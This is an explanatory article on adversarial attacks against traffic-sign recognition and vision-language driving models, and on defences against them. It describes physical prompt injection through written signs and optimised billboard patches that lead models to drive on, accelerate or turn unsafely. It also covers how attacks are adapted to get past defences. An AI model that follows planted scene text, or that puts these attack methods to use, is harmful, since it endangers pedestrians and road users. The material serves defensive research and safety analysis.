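Sign classifiers and detectors can report only the sign types they were trained on, so they have no output for a written sentence. If someone holds up a sentence on a sheet of paper, a classifier trained on GTSRB can at worst report one of its 43 signs, and a detector will probably report nothing.

A VLM converts the camera image into lists of numbers like those that represent its written instructions. A language model processes both together and writes the answer. Words on a billboard therefore reach the language model in a similar form to the developer's instructions, and it has no reliable way to distinguish which it should follow.

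Researchers noticed a related weakness before anyone applied it to driving. *Not What You Asked For*, a 2026 paper on household robots, describes early experiments with CLIP, the network that DiffSign uses to compare images with text. When researchers stuck a handwritten label on an object, CLIP identified the object as whatever the label named. In a later benchmark of 99 VLMs, misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

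The text in those tests changed what the model recognised, but a written command can also change what the model decides to do. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, separates such commands from attacks that corrupt the camera image. With a written command, the camera works properly and the model reads the words correctly, but then treats them as an instruction. Training the model to resist altered pixels would not correct that error, just as it would not have stopped the Ben-Gurion team's projected signs.

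### How CHAI searches for a sign

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for a sign that changes a VLM's decision. The name stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", meaning AI that controls a machine such as a car or drone. The attack is black-box and relies on querying the model, but the attacker also knows the developer's written instructions to the model, which is a considerable advantage.

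A sign's colours, as well as its words, can affect whether it misleads a model. In one test picture, pedestrians were crossing the road and someone held up a one-word sign. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly chose to stop. When the researchers changed only the sign's colours, GPT-4o chose to drive on.

CHAI therefore searches over both wording and appearance. Another language model proposes short phrases, learns which of them changed the target model's answer, and proposes more. A program then tries these phrases in different colours, keeps the most successful combinations and concentrates the next round on similar ones. The score of a sign s is

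the number of pictures i for which f(p, xᵢ with s) = tᵢ,

where f is the VLM, p its written instructions, xᵢ a picture and tᵢ the answer the attacker wants.

Scoring each sign on many pictures serves the same purpose as averaging over views in RP2. The researchers showed the benefit with a simulated drone that had to choose a safe roof to land on. Signs designed for a single picture worked in 84% of tests on the pictures they were made for, but in only 48% on new ones. A sign designed for many pictures worked in 73% of tests on the pictures it was made for and 71% on new ones.

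### Street photographs and a small robotic car

For the driving test, Burbano and colleagues used DriveLM, a method that asks a VLM a series of questions about six camera views before it chooses an action, such as braking or turning. They digitally added the signs to photographs from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. In a separate test, they put printed signs in front of a small robotic car whose path was blocked by another robot.

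The table shows how often GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public weights, gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs used in the search | GPT-4o | 6.2% | 81.8% |
| Photographs used in the search | InternVL2.5 | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| New photographs | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| New photographs | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
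| Robotic car, sign on the other robot | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robotic car, sign on the other robot | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o's results hardly changed on new photographs, so the attack did not depend on details of the pictures used in the search. The evidence for InternVL2.5 is weaker because the model gave the attacker's answer in a third of the new photographs even without a sign, and the sign added only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was more susceptible because it reads text better. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) also notes large differences between models.

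Most of the effect on GPT-4o came from the words. When the goal was to make the car drive on, CHAI's phrases worked in 66% of tests when shown in plain colours such as black and white. The full search raised this to 84%.

The "at least 87%" often quoted for the robotic car applies only to GPT-4o. It is a share of the model's answers to photographs taken in different positions and light, and the paper does not count collisions. For the comparison without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that carried the signs instead of using blank ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the words. However, GPT-4o's explanations suggest that the words mattered. One explanation included a warning that the car could collide if it moved forward, then a recommendation to move forward because the sign suggested it was safe.

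The researchers also tried a street scene that already had a real stop sign. GPT-4o chose to stop, but after they added their own sign, it chose to turn left. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so an attacker could use a language that few passers-by understand. These are individual examples without success rates.

Burbano and colleagues tested general-purpose models rather than ones trained for driving, and they did not test a production car. The DriveLM test used still photographs. Their only closed-loop test used the simulated drone, which chose the unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

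An attacker may not need to know the model's instructions. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, designed written signs without knowing what the user would ask, and report success rates above 80% on a small ground vehicle with a camera. They point out that VLMs are still too slow for most safety-critical control, so driving systems mainly use them for supporting tasks such as describing a scene. A misleading sign would do less harm in those tasks than if the model chose the car's path.

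### Patches on advertising panels

VLMs are also vulnerable to computed patterns with no readable message. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested three VLM driving designs (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD) in the CARLA simulator. The designs differ mainly in how they connect the image to the language model. LeapVAD also picks out critical objects, such as pedestrians, before deciding what to do.

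In one scene, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and the attacker places a patch on the advertising panel of a bus shelter to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, the car drives at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and the attacker places a patch on a billboard to make the model recommend turning towards the barrier.

Because the three models phrase their answers differently, the researchers used CLIP to measure how similar each answer was to a sentence recommending the unsafe action, rather than comparing labels. They adjusted the patch to increase this similarity without using gradients.

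| Model | Unsafe advice, no patch | Unsafe advice, crossing | Unsafe advice, motorway | Pedestrian mentioned, without → with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% → 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7% → 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6% → 48.2% |

With the patch at the crossing, LeapVAD gave unsafe advice in 68.4% of frames and mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2%. These figures add up to 116.6%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6% of frames. A check that the model had mentioned the pedestrian would have missed those errors. The true overlap is uncertain, though, because the researchers searched the descriptions for keywords, and one of them, "crossing", does not necessarily refer to a person.

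The researchers sampled a frame every half second, and the unsafe advice lasted for six to eight frames in a row on average, so a rule that waited for three matching answers would not have helped. The motorway figures are hard to reconcile with the set-up. The billboard becomes visible from 80 metres away, and a car travelling at 85 km/h covers that distance in 3.4 seconds. That is enough time for seven or eight frames, but the paper reports 8 to 12 per run.

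Fernandez and colleagues call these experiments closed-loop, but they report the models' advice, not collisions or the car's path. They did not print the patches. They also did not test an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern of the same size, so any large, unusual picture beside the road might cause part of the effect.

### Whether a patch works on another model

The same group tested whether patches transfer between models in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025). They computed a patch for each model and then tried it on the other two. The table gives the success rates at the pedestrian crossing.

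| Patch computed for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

On the motorway, the patches worked on the other models in 62% to 74% of frames. In these simulated scenes, an attacker would therefore have a good chance of affecting a car without knowing which of the three models it used. The patches still had success rates of 58% to 64% when the predictions of several models were combined.

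The researchers define the transfer rate as a patch's success on another model divided by its success on the model it was computed for. The Dolphins patch has a transfer rate to OmniDrive of 58.3/76.0, or 77%. The paper gives a range of 73% to 92% across both scenes, but one calculation appears to be wrong. The LeapVAD patch worked slightly better on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD itself, so its rate should be 72.1/71.7, or 101%. The paper gives 85%, which is 72.1 divided by OmniDrive's 84.4.

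The error affects the researchers' conclusion that OmniDrive's image encoder, the network that turns the picture into numbers, partly protects it because it differs from the similar encoders in Dolphins and LeapVAD. With the corrected figure, OmniDrive looks the most exposed of the three models. Patches made for the other models keep an average of 89% of their success on OmniDrive, compared with 82% on Dolphins and 81% on LeapVAD.

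Rankings of the three designs are unreliable. The two papers use the same simulator, crossing scene and patch size, but the success rate for OmniDrive is 71.8% in one and 84.4% in the other.

Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, digitally altered driving videos, using other models as surrogates. The attack succeeded in 71% to 97% of cases on two general-purpose VLMs but in only 46% to 47% on Dolphins, which is trained for driving, so such training may offer some protection. But they counted an attack as successful whenever the model's description shared less than half its wording with the original description, which can happen without any change in meaning or in the driving decision.

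### "Road Closed" and "Turn right"

Removing all text from the camera image would stop attacks that rely on words, but a car needs some of that text. If its route goes straight ahead, it must obey a "Road Closed" sign and ignore an advertisement with the words "Turn right". Both texts are real and easy to read, but only the sign has authority over the car.

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) examines simple defences for a robot arm, including telling the model to ignore instructions in the scene and using a program to cover up all text. These defences suit a machine that takes instructions only from its operator, but a car that used them could not follow road signs. Burbano and colleagues add that a car cannot accept instructions only from a fixed list of people, because it may have to follow a stranger directing traffic at roadworks.

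*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, which it calls trust boundary confusion, in seven VLMs. The two errors it measures are following misleading text and ignoring helpful text. Each model received a user's instruction and a picture containing text that conflicted with that instruction. The researchers counted a model as following the text if its plan was closer to the text's goal than to the user's.

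Their defence splits the decision into three calls to the VLM:

1. The observing step lists all the text and symbols in the picture.
2. The judging step compares them with the user's instruction and a set of safety rules, and labels them helpful or misleading.
3. The acting step follows the text if the label is "helpful" and the user if it is "misleading".

The success rates come from image editing and household robot tasks, not driving. Helpful text might be a copyright notice on a picture, and misleading text might be an instruction to make a different edit.

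| Model | Followed misleading text, before → after defence | Followed helpful text, before → after defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% → 0.7% | 65.0% → 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.7% → 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% → 0.7% | 45.3% → 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% → 3.3% | 9.3% → 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.5% → 0.7% | 2.0% → 90.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 3.0% → 2.3% | 5.0% → 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.0% → 38.0% |

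The models rarely followed misleading text even without the defence, so here the defence helped mainly by making them act on helpful text. GPT-5 read the text well but almost never used it in its plans, which suggests that better reading does not always make a model easier to mislead.

The low success rates for misleading text suggest that a car with a planned route might be harder to divert than the model in CHAI's driving test, which had no user instruction contradicting the sign. However, Chang and colleagues measured those rates using small text in a corner of the picture, and they did not search for the most effective wording. With stronger wording, misleading text succeeded against GPT-4o in 28.7% of image-editing tests, and the defence reduced this to 0.7%. A filter that removed all text blocked every misleading instruction, but it also stopped GPT-4o from following any helpful ones.

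Both the observing and judging steps are necessary. With only the observing step, Gemini followed misleading text in 36.0% of cases, up from 5.5%, presumably because listing the text drew attention to it. With only the judging step, Gemini and Claude ignored almost all the helpful text.

The defence is much less effective against an attack that contains no readable text. Chang and colleagues used full knowledge of Qwen2.5-VL to compute faint changes to the whole image. These changes produced the attacker's misleading plan in 85% to 94% of cases without the defence and 34% to 56% with it. They hardly transferred to other models, unlike the patches in the driving simulator, perhaps because large, visible patterns depend less on the details of one network.

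Chang and colleagues give only two driving examples, both edited photographs of real streets. Without the defence, a VLM told to drive ahead turned right because of an advertisement in one example and drove on past a "Road Closed" sign in the other. With the defence, it chose correctly both times. Two examples are too few to show how often the defence would work on a road, where a car passes many signs that apply to other lanes or vehicles.

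The three calls also take time. If each took one second, a car at 50 km/h would travel 42 metres before the last call finished. Chang and colleagues suggest training smaller models to do the observing and judging.

A harder problem is that the judging step has to infer a sign's authority from its words and surroundings, and an attacker can imitate both. Chang and colleagues expect attackers to use official-sounding language. A carmaker could let unverified text make the car more cautious but never less cautious. This rule would keep the car from following a sign that sends it towards pedestrians, but a forged "Road Closed" sign would still stop traffic, and the car would have to ignore a road worker's sign directing it past a red light.

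## Defences tested on traffic signs

Infrared filters stop only infrared light, GhostBusters detects only phantoms, and module-wise training applies only to end-to-end models with several stages. Most other defences are meant to protect an ordinary sign classifier from patches, and researchers usually test them by digitally adding patches to photographs. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *REAP*, warn that such tests can mislead if they ignore the sign's angle, position and lighting.

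### Covering every place a patch could be

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the output on a given image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents one that works with any classifier. It covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the set of masks must include one that hides the whole patch wherever it sits.

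For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the masks move in steps of s pixels and are m pixels wide, where

s = (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up, and m = p + s − 1.

With a 5-pixel patch on a 32-pixel image, six mask positions along each side give 36 masks, each 9 pixels wide and placed in steps of 5 pixels. Neighbouring masks overlap by 4 pixels, one less than the width of the patch, so a patch that sticks out of one mask fits inside the next.

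The software then labels the image in up to three steps:

1. It applies each mask on its own. If the classifier gives the same label all 36 times, the software returns that label.
2. If the labels differ, it takes each mask that produced a minority label and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If the label never changes, the software returns it.
3. If no minority label passes step 2, the software returns the majority label.

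Suppose a patch makes the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. Of the 36 masks, 34 give the label "speed limit", one gives "no entry", and the one that hides the patch gives "stop". The software adds second masks to the "no entry" image. One of them hides the patch and changes the label to "stop", so the software discards "no entry". In the "stop" image, the first mask already hides the patch, and the label stays the same whatever the second mask covers, so the software returns "stop".

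This works only if the classifier can recognise the sign behind any two masks. To certify an image, the researchers take a clean picture with a known label and try every pair of masks, as well as each mask alone. With 36 masks, that makes 666 combinations. If the classifier is right every time, no patch of the chosen size can produce a wrong result:

- A wrong label cannot win step 1, because the mask that hides the patch gives the right one.
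- A wrong label cannot pass step 2, because one of the second masks hides the patch.
- If the right label is in the minority, it passes step 2, so the software never reaches step 3.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass this check. Accuracy on those images is guaranteed not to fall below this share, even against an attacker who knows the defence. However, a car cannot certify the sign in front of it, because the check requires the correct label. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image.

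### A mask over the digits

A mask can hide the digits on a speed limit sign, whereas a masked photograph of a dog usually still shows enough of the dog to recognise. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, using 2,000 test images from GTSRB and a patch covering 2.4% of the image. A small network with ordinary training misclassified about 3% of images when a mask covered the border, but 50% to 59% when it covered the centre. The defence certified none of the 651 speed limit images.

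Their remedy is to train the classifier with part of every image hidden behind two of the defence's own masks. They favour central positions for these masks. The network has to learn to use whatever remains visible. The defence's masks and certification check stay the same, so the proof still holds.

| Network | Training | Clean images, no defence | Clean images, with defence | Certified | Attacked images, with defence |
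|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Ordinary | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small network | With masks | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | With masks | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

With ordinary training, the defence did slight harm. Without it, the two networks read 76.1% and 76.6% of the attacked images correctly.

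The certified figures for ordinary training are probably lower than the original defence would achieve. PatchCleanser already trains its classifier on images with randomly placed blank squares, according to *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023). Saxena and colleagues trained their comparison networks only on uncovered images, so some of the gain of more than 50 points probably comes from covering the training images at all rather than from using the defence's own masks.

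It is also unclear how far the training solves the problem with speed limits, because Saxena and colleagues give no separate figure for them after retraining. Speed limits make up about a third of the test images, so a defence that certified all the other signs but no speed limits would score 67%, more than the best result. The retrained small network no longer fails when one mask covers the centre, but certification requires it to work with two masks, which can hide more of the number.

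The retrained ResNet-50 with the defence misread 6.3% of clean images, compared with 0.8% for a normally trained one without it. Its 85.7% accuracy on attacked images is not guaranteed, because the researchers computed those patches against the undefended network and placed them at random. An attacker who took the defence into account could lower the accuracy, though not below 60.0% on the same images.

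### Outside the certificate

If a sign 60 cm across filled the image, a patch covering 2.4% of the image would be about 9 cm square. The stickers in the physical experiments were often much larger, covering about a fifth of the sign.

A defender can plan for a larger patch, but this requires larger masks, as *PatchDEMUX* (2025) notes. By the formula above, a patch covering 19% of a 32-pixel image needs masks 17 pixels wide, and two masks can hide more than half of the image. No classifier could then reliably read a two-digit number. Xiang and colleagues also adapted the method to several patches and other shapes, but the traffic sign results are for a single square patch.

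Attacks with light can also fall outside the certificate, because GhostStripe's stripes and the infrared mosaics spread across the sign and no small mask can cover them. The certificate applies only to the classifier, so it gives no protection if a patch hides the sign from the detector and leaves the classifier nothing to label. Masks also cannot expose a false sign on a poster, because there is no true sign underneath.

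Computing time is another concern. When all the labels agree, the software runs the classifier 36 times per image, or about 1,100 times a second for one sign in video at 30 frames per second. When they disagree, it may need up to 666 runs per image, or about 20,000 a second. An attacker could therefore slow the system down without changing its final answer.

### Training on attacked signs

Adversarial training offers no proof, but Yan and Yin consider it by far the most effective of the defences without one. The trainer looks for network weights w that minimise the average over all training images x of

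max over d of J(f(x + d), y),

where f is the classifier, y the correct label, d a permitted change and J the loss. In each round, the trainer computes a new attack on the current network and adjusts the weights.

How well adversarial training protects a classifier depends on which image changes it is trained against. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found that training against faint changes to the whole image gave little protection from RP2-style stickers, so they trained a LISA classifier against patterned rectangles instead. Their method slides a grey rectangle over each image to find the position that most increases the classifier's loss, then computes the pattern that increases the loss most when placed there. A faster version tries only the ten most promising positions.

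The table also includes randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label.

| Training | All signs, no attack | Stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 25% |
| Faint changes to the whole image | 97.0% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 62.5% |
| Rectangles, faster search | 95.8% | 84% |
| Rectangles, full search | 92.5% | 90.5% |

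The rectangles covered about 5% of the image and differed in shape and position from the RP2 stickers, so the network had learned something more general than one pattern. However, the sticker test used only 40 stop signs, and Wu and colleagues added the stickers digitally. In a separate test with a single patch on many types of sign, accuracy after the faster training was 88% when the patch covered a tenth of the image and 59% when it covered a quarter.

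Training with the full search raised the error rate on unaltered signs from 1.3% to 7.5% (middle column). It would therefore reduce the total number of errors only if more than about one sign in 12 carried stickers, and nobody has documented attacks nearly that common. But an error caused by an attack can do more harm than an ordinary one, because the attacker can choose a dangerous junction and a pattern that keeps working from frame to frame.

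*Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that adversarial training always lowers ordinary accuracy in practice, but some theoretical work questions whether it has to. One reason for doubt is that people read clean signs and signs with stickers equally well.

### Training with written descriptions

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* presents LAMDA, a method that trains without attacked images. LAMDA uses a vision-language model to describe each type of sign, for example as a white sign with a red border and the number 50. A version of CLIP turns the descriptions and sign names into lists of numbers, which stay fixed.

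The classifier then trains on ordinary photographs with the loss

L = L₁ + L₂ + L₃.

L₁ is the usual penalty for a wrong label. L₂ is small when the network's internal features for an image match the description of the right sign better than those of other signs. L₃ takes account of similar names, so that the network treats "speed limit 30" as closer to "speed limit 50" than to "no entry". The aim is to tie the network to a sign's shape, border and symbol so that it depends less on the subtle features that attackers exploit. After training, the carmaker can discard the text components, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

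The LAMDA defence raised the number of correct readings from 6 to 12 out of 16 in the physical test with the RP2 bars. The readings are not independent, because they come from four classifiers run on the same four photographs of one sign. Even if they were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

The digital tests are larger and show a much smaller benefit. Against RP2, LAMDA improved accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage points across four networks and two data sets, compared with 37.5 points in the physical test. On one network, JPEG compression helped twice as much as LAMDA against RP2, but it made the same network much less accurate against artificial shadows. Of the ten methods compared, which did not include adversarial training, only LAMDA never lowered accuracy under attack.

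The reported gains put all four networks at 99.99% accuracy on unaltered German signs, which looks too good given that they started at different levels, from 96.0% to 99.5%.

The researchers computed all the attacks on other classifiers, so the tests measured only black-box transfer. They left testing against attackers with access to the defended network for future work. LAMDA may have made the network harder to fool in general, or only less similar to the classifiers used to compute the attacks.

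### Redesigning the signs

Road authorities decide what signs look like, so signs, unlike pedestrians or animals, can be redesigned to make attacks harder. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, extended adversarial training to adjust the sign as well as the network. They searched for the sign design and network weights that together give the lowest average loss under the worst permitted attack.

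They kept the outer shape and border, which tell drivers whether a sign is a warning or a prohibition, and changed only the symbol and its colour. For each of seven signs, they collected five alternative symbols, trained networks on each version and kept the symbol that best withstood attack. They used gradients to choose the colours, which can be changed gradually. In each round, they attacked the signs, calculated which small colour change would lower the loss, and continued training the network with the new colour.

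The table compares the old and new designs under an attack with several digital stickers covering about 5% of the image. All the networks had adversarial training.

| Network | Design | No attack | With stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Current signs | 95.8% | 67.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Redesigned signs | 97.1% | 83.9% |
| MobileNet | Current signs | 92.5% | 45.3% |
| MobileNet | Redesigned signs | 95.6% | 69.9% |

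Unlike adversarial training alone, the redesign improved accuracy on unattacked signs too. Most of the benefit came from the colours. Choosing very different colours at random worked less well than optimising them, so the gain did not come from contrast alone.

In an online study with 108 participants, those who saw the redesigned signs identified 93% correctly, compared with 94% for current signs. However, participants first saw a key explaining all seven signs and then had as long as they liked. A driver at 100 km/h would have no key and little time to identify an unfamiliar green or purple symbol. Shua and colleagues also note that they did not design the signs for colour-blind people.

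Yang (2024), in *RED*, proposes the more drastic change of giving each type of sign a background of squares in its own colours. This addresses the problem that PatchCleanser has with speed limits, because any visible part of the background can identify the sign. The software classifies many small parts of the image separately and takes a majority vote. For American signs with a patch over 30% of the image, the vote was right 63% of the time with current designs and 95% with the new ones. On photographs of printed signs, accuracy was 93% to 99% with several kinds of patch. But a stop sign with a multicoloured background would lose the red that drivers recognise from a distance. If drivers read the number and cars rely on the colours, a forger could also print a sign that shows one limit to drivers and another to cars.

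Shua and colleagues write that their approach is not ready for real roads. They tested seven of at least 43 sign types, and none of the seven had a number on it. To adopt the approach, a country would have to change its sign standard and replace its signs. During the changeover, cars would have to read both designs, and attackers could keep using the old one.

### Maps, repeated readings and signed signs

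A carmaker can also keep the classifier unchanged and check its output against other information. A map of known signs helps against all three of an attacker's goals. The car can use the map to supply a stop sign that a patch has hidden, to detect a conflict when tape makes a 35 sign read as 85, and to flag as doubtful a stop sign that appears where the map shows none.

Temporary roadworks are difficult to handle when a car checks signs against a map. Suppose the map gives a limit of 120 km/h and the camera reads 60. A car that follows the map may drive through roadworks at twice the limit, but if it follows the camera, anyone with a printed 60 sign can slow it down. Taking the lower of the two limits is safer for the road workers, but a false 60 sign would still slow the car. This rule also can't detect a hidden roadworks sign, since the map has no record of it.

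More frequent updates would narrow this gap. *MobilBye* suggests that a navigation app such as Waze could build a database of signs, and *bAdvertisement* suggests that cars could share what they detect. The first cars to reach a new sign would still have nothing to compare it with, and an attacker might send false reports.

Requiring several frames to agree on a label reduces intermittent errors. If a classifier is wrong in 30% of frames and the errors are independent, a majority vote over 11 frames is wrong only 8% of the time. But if an attack raises the error rate to 70%, the vote is wrong 92% of the time. Voting therefore helps against weak attacks but makes strong ones more reliable. The most consistent false labels from the infrared lamp would pass any such check.

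*MobilBye* describes machine-readable codes as the most effective way to expose a fake sign. Each real sign would carry a QR code with its type, its coordinates and a digital signature. The road authority would create the signature with a secret key, and the car would check it with a public one. Someone without the secret key could not produce a valid code for a new sign. If someone copied a code from another street, the coordinates would not match the car's position, unless the attacker also sent the car false GPS signals.

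The code does not help if an attacker covers it, and it may be readable only when the car is close. Suppose the code is 20 cm wide, with 40 squares along each side, and the camera needs two pixels per square. A car with the camera from the GhostStripe tests could then read it from about 10 metres, too late to stop from 50 km/h. Signs that send the same information by radio, another idea in *bAdvertisement*, would avoid this problem, but attackers can jam radio signals.

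A code that contains coordinates is valid in only one place, so a roadworks crew would need a new code each time it moved a portable sign. *bAdvertisement* proposes that cars ignore signs without a code. Until every sign had one, these cars would miss real signs, including those a crew put up in an emergency. Both papers suggest these checks but do not report tests of them.

### When the attacker knows the defence

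A defence can do well against existing attacks because nobody designed them to overcome it. For example, some defences round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a standard attack makes no progress. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient and put it back to check the result. An attack that takes account of the defence is called adaptive.

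Wu and colleagues' rectangle training held up less well against a new attack that Shua and colleagues designed to test it. They first tried the original RP2 sticker positions, which rarely fooled networks trained this way. They then searched each image for the four positions where small squares did the most damage, and optimised the squares' colours. The four squares were more effective than any other attack they tried, including the single rectangle used in the training.

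Under the new attack, the better of the two defended networks correctly classified only 67.5% of current signs (see the table above). Wu and colleagues had measured 84% to 90.5% accuracy with RP2 stickers. The two studies used different networks and signs, so the size of the drop is uncertain, and the training may still give some protection. But anyone who had tested it only with RP2 stickers would have badly overestimated that protection.

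In Yang's tests, voting over small parts of the image gave the right answer for 75% of current American signs when one patch covered a tenth of the image, and for 63% when the attacker used several smaller patches to affect more of the votes.

An attacker can sometimes evade a defence just by choosing a suitable picture. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tested its false signs against ContraNet, which looks for a mismatch between what a picture shows and the features that led to its label. ContraNet caught the false signs without text but missed those with text. An attacker who knew this would add some lettering, although that would make the poster look more like a real sign to passers-by. The patch detector NAPGuard did little against either kind, because the pictures look natural.

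### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 155, the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. Manufacturers must run an audited security management system, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, take proportionate measures, test them and watch for attacks on cars in use. The regulation's list of threats mostly covers networks, software updates and wireless connections, but it includes interference with sensors. The regulation does not prescribe a test with altered signs or a minimum accuracy under attack. Each manufacturer therefore uses its own risk assessment to decide how much protection a car needs against a sticker on a sign, and the approval authority must accept that assessment.

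The technical standards leave the same freedom. ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to assess and manage security risks during a car's development, but doesn't specify how well a classifier must resist a patch. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that misreads a dirty sign, and it excludes cyberattacks. Both standards can easily miss an adversarial sticker, because the error is deliberate but nobody has broken into the car's electronics.

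The United States does not apply Regulation No. 155, but its road safety agency published voluntary cybersecurity guidance in 2022 that advises manufacturers to consider modified road signs among the risks to a car's sensors.
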